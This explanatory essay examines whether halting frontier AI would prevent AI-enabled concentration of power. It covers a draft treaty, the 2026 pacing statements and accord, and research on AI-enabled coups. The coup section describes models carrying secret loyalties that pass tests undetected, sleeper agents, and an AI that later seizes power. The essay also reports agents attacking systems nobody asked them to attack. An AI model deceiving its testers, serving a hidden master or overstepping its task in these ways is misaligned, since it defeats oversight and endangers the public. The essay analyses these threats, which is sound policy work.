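# Preventing AI-enabled concentration of power as a reason to halt frontier AI

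## What would a halt to frontier AI forbid, and whose power is it meant to check?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a court ruling and help plan an experiment, while older AI systems mostly did one job each. Building a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so few organisations can do it. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are the main American developers, and their closest rivals are in China.

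Since at least 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed halting or slowing frontier AI development. Many of them fear AI systems that escape human control. Some also worry about power concentration, in which economic, political or military power shifts to so few people or bodies that others can no longer check them. They think this could happen if a company, a government or a handful of individuals at the top of either builds the strongest AI first. Opponents of a halt often share this worry but argue that a halt would itself concentrate power, by fixing today's leaders in place, favouring the states already ahead, and handing control to whoever enforces the stop and decides when it ends.

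Much of this dispute turns on what kind of power people have in mind, and on what exactly would become illegal.

### When power counts as unchecked

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". Authoritarian rulers and monopolists have done great harm with such power without AI, so Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases that meet three conditions: AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire the power, that actor or group then severely disempowers a majority of people, and the resulting order "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

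That last condition is about unchecked power. People can check a powerful person if they can refuse, punish or replace him. Kings have needed generals, company founders have needed boards, and workers can withhold their labour. Even when these checks fail, rulers die and their successors change course. Even very great power becomes unchecked only once these limits are gone.

This is a demanding standard. A firm that sells 90% of a product does not meet it if courts can still break the firm up, and neither does a dictator who could still lose his army's loyalty. So a person can expect AI to make a few companies enormously rich and still doubt that it will lead to extreme concentration of power as Stead and Hobbs define it.

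Power can gather in four places, and different people check it in each. Inside a single firm, the board, the senior managers and the staff whose work the firm needs do this. Stead and Hobbs suggest that loyal AI systems could carry out a leader's wishes without involving any of them.

Competitors and customers normally check a firm's power, but they already have little room to do so in the hardware that AI needs. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. These shares show how much everyone else depends on these companies, but they fall well short of showing unchecked power, since the three cloud companies compete with one another and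 governments can still regulate them all.

Citizens can check their government because rulers need soldiers to obey, officials to do the paperwork, and people to work. The fear of an AI-enabled coup is that a small group could seize power illegitimately by relying on AI for what once required many people's help.

Rival states hold each other back with their economies and armies. What matters here is the lead, meaning how far one developer or state is ahead of the next, usually measured in months of progress. Leads are currently short. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that American companies seldom lead one another by more than a few months, or China by more than six to twelve. A lead that small is alarming only if having it helps the leader extend it.

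Advocates of a halt tend to focus on whoever first builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that on the present course a private company, perhaps with government partners, will build it. They think that if its makers could control it, that control would rest with perhaps one to ten people. Power would then be concentrated inside one firm, and those few people could outmatch their competitors, their own government and every other state at once.

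### Four different things people call a halt

A halt is any binding stop to developing AI beyond some level. A company that postpones its own next model has only paused, because it can change its mind at any time.

A permanent prohibition includes no procedure for lifting it. Scher and colleagues give the example of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, whose first article forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people. The main AI proposals are instead mostly conditional moratoriums, which last until an agreed test, known as a relaxation condition, is met. One example is a statement, signed by tens of thousands of people in late 2025, that called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement sets no numerical threshold for either condition.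 A moratorium can also run for a fixed term. Scher and colleagues consider five years, which they think might reduce the risk substantially but might also prove too short.

Under a ceiling, nobody may build AI beyond a set level, but developers below that level may keep advancing until they reach it. In principle, this stops the leaders while the followers close the gap, so a ceiling is the form of halt that most obviously affects who is ahead. How much of the gap closes depends on where the ceiling is set and on what happens to models already above it.

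A slowdown, which its supporters call pacing, reduces everyone's rate of progress but lets the frontier keep moving, unlike a halt. If everyone slows by the same proportion, their ranking stays the same.

A proposal can combine these forms. The most detailed one, the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, is a moratorium with conditions for lifting it, and its main practical restriction is a ceiling.

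### The draft treaty, limit by limit

The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Article I of their draft forbids each member state to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means". This ban alone would be hard to apply, since nobody knows which model would turn out to be superintelligent, so the draft also limits things inspectors can count.

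The main unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic on a chip. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, and the total FLOP used is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capability directly, but no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. The draft distinguishes training new models from post-training, which is further training of a model after its initial run. The post-training limit also covers any new training of a model older than the treaty.

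| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training, including any further training of older models | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Training between the monitoring line and the relevant ban | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring; listed methods only |
| Smaller training runs | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Owning linked AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Declared and monitored sites only |
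| Owning fewer chips | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | Legal outside those sites |

The rule on chips is there to protect the rule on training. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. Scher and colleagues calculate that a run of 10²² FLOP would take them around a week. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about two years, so someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could not secretly train a forbidden new model in any useful time. The rule protects less well against changes to older models, because the same cluster would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training in about ten weeks.

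The draft deliberately sets a low ceiling on training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. By mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. Developers have published the weights (the internal numbers that make a model work) of many of these, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody could realistically stop people from using them. They would therefore let people keep running old models and bar only large modifications. Exempting what already exists from a new rule is known as grandfathering, and here it would favor the leaders. A follower could train models with up to 10²⁴ FLOP but could not reach the level the leaders had attained before the halt, except by using models the leaders had released.

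A limit on computation would not work for long on its own, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen threefold each year. If that trend continued for five years, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a run of 243 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the starting year's efficiency. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. The draft therefore restricts research on more powerful general AI, along with research that would undermine verification. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

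Under the treaty, companies could keep running existing models, and owners of large data centres would keep their property but be monitored. The treaty's technical body could also authorise exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above the 10²⁴ threshold. The United States and China would hold the deciding votes and send the inspectors.

Scher and colleagues say their main concern is AI that nobody controls. They think a halt would also help with other dangers, and that people who don't fear runaway AI might support it for those reasons. Their plan lists power concentration among several problems that world leaders "may also wish" to see solved before they lift the restrictions. A treaty designed mainly to prevent concentration of power might look rather different.

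The draft has also become outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues judged it technically sufficient for the AI of 2025, but warned that once a model exists that can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive measures. In 2026, frontier AI developers began to say publicly that they were getting close to that point.

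### From a letter to an accord: the calls to slow down in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that the option would exist. They did not ask for a halt or an immediate slowdown.

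Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He said he had changed his mind because AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since roughly that summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought companies could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on safety research. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

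He said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and promised that a coordinated slowdown would come without "sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That promise is reassuring for investors and the White House, but less so for anyone worried about concentrated power, because the leading companies and country would keep their lead.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI responded favourably in public, within hours by Parekh's account, and so did the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dissented, and Washington then called the whole thing a hoax. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that racing for market share was dangerous, but noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

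For the moment, the White House's answer was yes. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The document, a page of text and a page of signatures, is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia.

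webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits". The company monitors its models during training and use, for instance for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks or biology, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team verifies that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor assesses it as well, and an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems. The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

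None of the four layers limits how large a model may be or how fast a company may build the next one. The Accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump called it "morally binding". If it checks anyone's power, it does so inside the firm, where a board committee with its own line to the auditors could constrain a chief executive. It does not change the balance of power between firms or between states. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The public seemed readier than the government to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken earlier that month, cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact,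 back data centre expansion* (2026), 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation and some steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. The company would wait 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end even the training delay when it likes.

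Amodei still opposed a halt itself, writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The reason he puts first is about power: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also expects great benefits from AI and believes that people can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

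## How could AI give a small group power that nobody can check?

Amodei's fear that authoritarian states might build AI first makes sense only if latecomers could neither catch up nor defend themselves. Few technologies give the first builder that much advantage, but Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change society, argues that AI could. Its argument starts from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone.

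### What a coup has always needed

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that an autocrat's repression is limited by what the people who carry out his orders are willing to do.

However, plotters don't need everybody's help. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Soldiers don't want to shoot one another, so each wants to be on the winning side, and the outcome depends on what they believe the others will do. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already won. Or they gather the generals, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait to see if anyone objects. This way, a tenth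 of an army can take over a country even if the rest would prefer the old government.

The same logic protects mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stand by the constitution. Rulers also need cooperation after a coup, because a country doesn't function if too many people stop cooperating. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually handed power back.

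### Loyal machines, and machines nobody else has

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills most useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. On one forecast, the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second by 2030, while estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of it. They think the upper end of that range is more likely.

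"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three risk factors. The simplest is singular loyalty, where an AI workforce obeys one leader and nobody else. It is most worrying in an army whose robots and drones can fully replace soldiers. An army might build such a force without anyone intending a coup, because the head of state is often its formal commander, today's military AI simply follows instructions, and a war could rush the decision. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might even permit robots that just obey the president, although he thinks that would violate the intention behind the Constitution. A plotter would not need every robot to obey. If 10% followed the plotter and the other 90% had instructions to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter would win, just as a few battalions can win today when the rest of the army stands aside.

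An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is best placed to arrange this. He could replace his researchers with AI that obeys him and order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, until one of them was installed in a country's military drones. The army might test the drones thoroughly before buying them, but by then the systems would be able to pass the tests without revealing their loyalty.

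Researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them. In April 2025, Davidson et al. judged this sort of deception crude and easy to find, and thought it would be very difficult for someone to plant a hidden loyalty in a prominent model without their co-workers noticing. They expect that protection to weaken as AI takes over the co-workers' jobs.

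The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, which means a few people have far stronger AI than everyone else. Plotters with this access wouldn't need to wait for the army to adopt AI, because they could have AI design weapons and build them in automated factories, with no workers to raise the alarm. If the army already had autonomous weapons, the plotters could hack them. They could also use AI to look for weak points in the constitution and write better propaganda than their opponents.

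Access to the strongest AI models could narrow in two ways. Rising costs, faster progress or a government takeover could reduce the number of developers. Within each developer, executives could demand unmonitored use of models that other staff can use only with restrictions. Once AI does the research, most staff would have no reason to use the strongest models.

Davidson thinks loyal robots alone would be enough to give a head of state unchecked power, because it would be fairly obvious how to use them. He is much less sure that exclusive access to AI would be enough by itself, because without the army it would work only if AI could invent and build decisive weapons very quickly. He also expects AI to master strategic planning later than coding or mathematics, because it is harder to generate training signals for it.

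The threat from companies has little precedent. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had turned its weapons on its own government. A manufacturer that tried would have needed soldiers to use the weapons and rival suppliers to join in. A company whose AI both designed and operated the weapons would need no soldiers, and if it were the army's only supplier, it would have no rivals to persuade.

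### When a government no longer needs its people

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how power could also concentrate without a coup. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. Strikes would also lose their force, because employers would no longer need the strikers' labour.

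The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Anyone who runs something that large has to persuade many people that it is acceptable, or at least worth the pay, unless AI does the work instead.

The state could pay displaced workers generously, and they might live better than anyone does now, but without bargaining power they would depend on the goodwill of whoever paid them. They would still have the vote, but 80,000 Hours worries that elections every few years would be too slow to matter if the economy changed completely between them, and that lobbying and misinformation would distort them.

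This argument is weakest on timing. Voters, courts and newspapers have power today, and they could use it to get AI companies taxed and the proceeds shared while politicians still need them. Whether they would have time depends on how fast AI replaces workers, which is very uncertain. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Some critics thought he had committed the "lump of labor" fallacy of assuming there is only a fixed amount of work to go round. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to do all human work by 2047 when asked about tasks, and by 2116 when asked about occupations.

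### How one country might outgrow the others

A state could in principle dominate the world without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author labels speculative, starts from the observation that economies now grow roughly exponentially. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, the ratio stays the same.

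AI that could do all mental and physical work might change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more of them. The growth rate itself would then rise with the size of the economy. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. An economy following this equation grows at the rate kY, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose that one country starts with twice the output of another. By the time the smaller has grown by a third, the larger has doubled, and is three times its size. When the smaller has grown by two-thirds, the larger has quintupled, and the ratio is six to one. Soon afterwards the equation gives infinite output, which no economy can reach, so it is useful only for showing how a gap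 opens.

In practice countries trade, and a group of trading countries grows like a single large economy. A country therefore has to produce more than half of the world's output before it can outgrow everyone else combined. The United States produces about a quarter. But Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

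The bigger problem for a country trying to outgrow the rest is that other countries can copy what it had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Most of the world's workers and factories are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would probably make the most money by helping factories in countries like Germany build robots, and those robots would then be abroad. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. That effort would be expensive and, in a democracy, unpopular, but a small group that had already seized control of the country would find it easier.

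### A six-month lead, worked through

Growth like this would take years. AI research might accelerate much sooner, because the AI it produces can also do the research. Amodei describes a "runaway advantage" in which each generation of AI helps to build the next, so whoever leads may pull further ahead.

A developer with a small lead could gain a much larger one by using AI to speed up its research. For example, a developer might be six months ahead of its rival when AI starts doing most of its research, and then progress ten times faster. If the rival continues at the old pace, it reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 60 months at the old pace, so its lead has grown from six months to 60.

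The follower now speeds up tenfold too, and in six more months it will be where the leader is today. The leader is still six months ahead, as it always was, but six months now brings as much progress as five years did before the speedup. If AI progress were spread evenly, the follower would be using the equivalent of a 2021 model against one from 2026. This lead gives the leader unchecked power only if the leader uses it to do something the follower cannot undo. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the leader could buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their training runs.

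The example assumes that the speedup is sudden and stays at tenfold for the whole six months, that both developers have the chips they need, and that the follower learns nothing from the leader. The lead shrinks considerably if any of these assumptions is wrong. In each row below, the lead is the leader's new pace multiplied by the time the follower needs to reach the same point.

| Assumption | Leader's pace | Follower's pace while catching up | Time needed | Lead at that point |
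|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10× | 1× | 6 months | 60 months |
| AI only doubles the pace | 2× | 1× | 6 months | 12 months |
| The leader starts two months ahead | 10× | 1× | 2 months | 20 months |
| The follower copies, and triples its pace | 10× | 3× | 2 months | 20 months |
| A fifth of the work cannot go faster | 3.6× | 1× | 6 months | 21 months |

Davidson's forecast gives some support to the guess of a tenfold speedup. He estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. That is nine times the old pace, and he compares the resulting gap to the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. But his estimate also implies that slower progress is more likely than not, and it assumes full automation, which is a higher bar than the one in the example.

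### What could break the arithmetic

The most direct objection is that computing power is scarce. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether AI could keep improving itself without more chips. Eth and Davidson concluded from past rates of improvement that it might, because the extra research effort could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But they also identified two bottlenecks: training a model from scratch takes months, and testing new ideas often requires a lot of computation.

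The last row of the table shows why this matters. If a fifth of research time goes on waiting for experiments and AI does everything else ten times faster, the whole process speeds up only 3.6 times. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the process would be at most five times faster. Eth and Davidson found possible ways around both bottlenecks, but it is still unclear whether these would work in practice.

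Developers' ideas also leak to competitors. OpenAI announced its o1 model with a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computation to answer. According to Forethought, that graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that developers with less money have often matched frontier capabilities a year or two later. They also count more than 20 groups that have trained models in the top cost bracket since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades.

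Rivals may find it harder to copy the leader, though. In a comment under the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader argued that once AI has replaced the human researchers, no person will know the secrets, so rivals will have nobody to recruit as a spy. A developer that kept its best model private would also prevent rivals from training on the model's answers. A follower that takes a year or two to catch up would be too late if the leader needs only six months.

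The leader might also lose control of his own AI, which would then hold the power instead of him. This risk offers some protection, because a leader who knows that his AI is unreliable would be foolish to give it an army. Davidson replies that the dangerous case is an AI that seems reliable but isn't. The leader would go ahead with the coup, succeed, and later lose power to the AI that had helped him, and everyone else would lose power whether or not he kept control of it.

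Anthropic has become less sure of its control over its models. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their makers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### What the laboratories already keep to themselves

In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that all three risk factors depended on AI much more advanced than any that existed at the time. Of the three, exclusive access has since come closest to happening.

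On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners (Willison, 2026). The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system, and Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to fix them. It later gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

Its successors are still restricted. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted security teams and life scientists, according to the product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Everyone else can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. The two perform almost equally in most work. On one test of scientific research tasks, the restricted version scored 75.3% and the public one 74.6%. Anthropic mainly withholds the model's cybersecurity and biology abilities. Hacking is one of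 the abilities Davidson and colleagues worry about, but here many independent organisations have it, which is much less dangerous than one person having it. The US government also affects who gets access. At one point in 2026, its export controls made the earlier Mythos 5 unavailable, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations once the government approved.

Models that a company never releases are closer to what Davidson and colleagues describe. In August Anthropic disclosed one, which it called Model 2, that its staff were using heavily and that it had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

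吕 (2026), in the Yicai article *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, reported that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of 449 real research problems from inside Anthropic, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. It also estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. At that pace, a six-month lead would grow to less than twelve months, far short of 60.

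That estimate may already be out of date. When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1, it still judged that the model was well below its human researchers and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. But the acceleration Amodei described in his September essay suggests otherwise. Anthropic also admitted in August that its most concrete task-based tests no longer distinguished between its strongest models, so outsiders would struggle to settle the question even if they had the scores.

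By November, Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen anonymous sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). An Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Both companies were struggling to make such models safe enough to release, and people inside them were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally.

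If the companies kept their models internal, they would do so for safety, but they would still have exclusive access to them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

So far nobody has shown that an executive has a model his own staff cannot use. Staff across Anthropic used Model 2 daily, and two dozen people talked to a reporter about what their employers were building. Davidson and colleagues expect automation to remove the check that such people provide.

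There is less evidence about secret loyalties, and most of it comes from the companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that disclosed Model 2, rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and a planted loyalty would presumably count as that. But the same report included an example of how long an unwanted change can go unnoticed. According to 吕, an internal setting accidentally switched off the filter against dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors. It also switched off the logs, so Anthropic's normal monitoring missed the problem for almost a year, during which the contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, but someone who made such a change deliberately would presumably try harder to hide it.

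The rest of the mechanism is still a forecast. Amodei wrote in 2026 that the drones in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous, so a leader who wants to take over a country still has to persuade soldiers. No country produces more than about a quarter of the world's output, and no company produces even 1%. No developer has reported the tenfold acceleration assumed in the worked example.

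## Why would a halt prevent that dominance?

People who want a halt can use this lack of evidence. If nobody yet has AI that could take over a country, there is still time to make sure nobody gets it. Campaigners seldom set the argument out step by step, but put together from what they write, it has four premises:

1. Nobody can gain unchecked dominance with today's AI. That would take capabilities that do not exist yet.
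2. A halt that binds everyone would keep anyone from reaching those capabilities.
3. Without a halt, laws and institutions could not adapt before someone reached them.
4. The power that people must create to run a halt is smaller than the power it prevents, and easier to check.

### Testing the premises

The claim that today's AI is too weak for dominance is the easiest to check. Soldiers still do most of the fighting, and in August Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. But this evidence goes out of date quickly, and some routes to power may not need superintelligence. Davidson's army of loyal robots, for example, has to be reliable more than brilliant. The draft treaty makes exceptions for self-driving vehicles, whose software has a lot in common with that of self-driving weapons, so a halt aimed at general-purpose models could leave that route open.

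Derek Levine, a commentator on US-China relations, argued in Asia Times that power is already concentrating because a few companies and states increasingly control the systems through which people learn about the world. Levine considers this a more serious danger than runaway AI, but thinks the answer "is not to slow artificial intelligence". He favors more competition and transparency. If he is right, a halt would come too late to prevent this kind of power, since existing models provide it. It is also a much weaker kind, because users can switch to another system and governments can still regulate the companies.

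Experts disagree about whether frontier AI will stay concentrated. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to develop it in 2035, and 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. The outcome depends largely on whether making models bigger keeps improving them, because that would keep frontier development expensive. Windows on Theory's essay *All Watched Over* (2026) also links concentration to scale. It warns that concentration could be the "default path" because AI is moving into ever larger data centres, whereas computers got smaller and more widely distributed from the 1970s on.

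The claim that a universal halt would work is true almost by definition. If nobody may build beyond a certain level and everybody complies, nobody gets beyond it. The difficulty is in getting everybody to comply, and the evidence for that comes from chip inspections and past treaties. The politics are not encouraging. At the United Nations in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. (Middle powers, states with real influence but no frontier developers to rival America's or China's, have their own reasons to want a halt.)

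A universal halt would also have to start early enough, because AI companies already have unreleased models, and a limit on training would let them keep using those models internally. It would have to end well too, because computing power and methods could build up during the halt, and whoever had them could use them all at once afterwards, a problem called overhang. In *Mitigating pause failures*, the campaign group PauseAI doubts that an overhang is likely, but it would also pause relevant hardware improvements, and it wants nobody to resume until people know how to build safe AI.

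Most of the evidence on whether institutions could adapt in time is about how fast legislators work. The European Union took four years to agree on its general data protection law. Davidson thinks AI could make years of progress within months once it fully automates its own research. If it did, a legislature that started work when the acceleration began would probably finish far too late.

But a halt also requires a law, and one of the hardest to pass. If Congress can't agree on rules for military robots or for audits of AI companies, it is not obvious why it could agree on a ban and then persuade China to join. Supporters can reply that a ban is easier to write than a good set of rules, and that a frightening incident might get one passed quickly. That seems plausible, but it weakens the premise to the claim that governments can stop a technology faster than they can adapt to it. The halt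 would then be only as useful as what governments did with the extra time, because if they did nothing for five years, they would face the same companies with the same laws.

The weakest premise is that the power to run a halt is the lesser danger, because it compares two kinds of power that nobody has observed. There is a reasonable argument for it. An inspectorate can forbid things, but that power doesn't let it design weapons or run an economy. Its inspectors can resign, leak or refuse orders, and legislators can cut its budget. AI-enabled dominance is dangerous because it would remove those checks.

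How well this argument works depends on how powerful the inspectorate is. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier AI at every stage of its life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". American cabinet agencies normally answer to the president, who also commands the army. If such an agency kept the strongest models for its own testing, the government would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

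### Who argues for a halt on these grounds

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against building superintelligence, comes closest to the full argument. His essay *Keep the Future Human* is mostly about people losing control of AI. He wants governments to close the "Gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable at once, and to let companies keep building less dangerous "Tool AI". In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on alternatives, he turns to concentration of power as "another valid lens".

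Aguirre argues that AI smarter than humans could replace people and whole groups of people. If a company or a government controls it, power will concentrate there. If nobody controls it, it will take power for itself. He therefore calls closing the Gates "the very first and most important step" against concentration of power. The argument would still hold if AI were reliably obedient, because it explicitly covers that case, but Aguirre doesn't expect that case to arise. Keep the Future Human has since announced another essay by him. According to its subtitle, superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

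He also doesn't think closing the Gates is enough. Companies could still profit enormously from Tool AI, so he suggests AI built by governments or nonprofits, AI assistants with a legal duty to their users, and a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens. He has doubts about open models as a remedy, and notes that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems even though open alternatives exist.

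The Future of Life Institute's public documents mostly keep concentration of power separate from loss of control. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a heading on avoiding concentration of power, which starts with AI monopolies. When the institute announced the declaration in its *Statement of shared principles on AI*, it warned of AI "concentrating extraordinary power within a handful of billionaires and their machines". But the declaration's clause on superintelligence comes under a different heading, "Keeping Humans in Charge". The institute seems to treat concentrated power as a reason to break up monopolies, and loss of control as the reason to halt.

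Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, addressed only the second worry. He asked for licences, legal liability and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. That process could turn a six-month lead into a five-year one, so halting it would do a lot to prevent dominance. But his stated reason was that companies "have already lost control of their products", and he didn't mention who would hold power if they hadn't.

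Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, also argues from accidents. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", meaning an incident that reveals a danger before it becomes a catastrophe. If AI became reliably obedient, it would not produce such incidents, and this reason for a prohibition would disappear.

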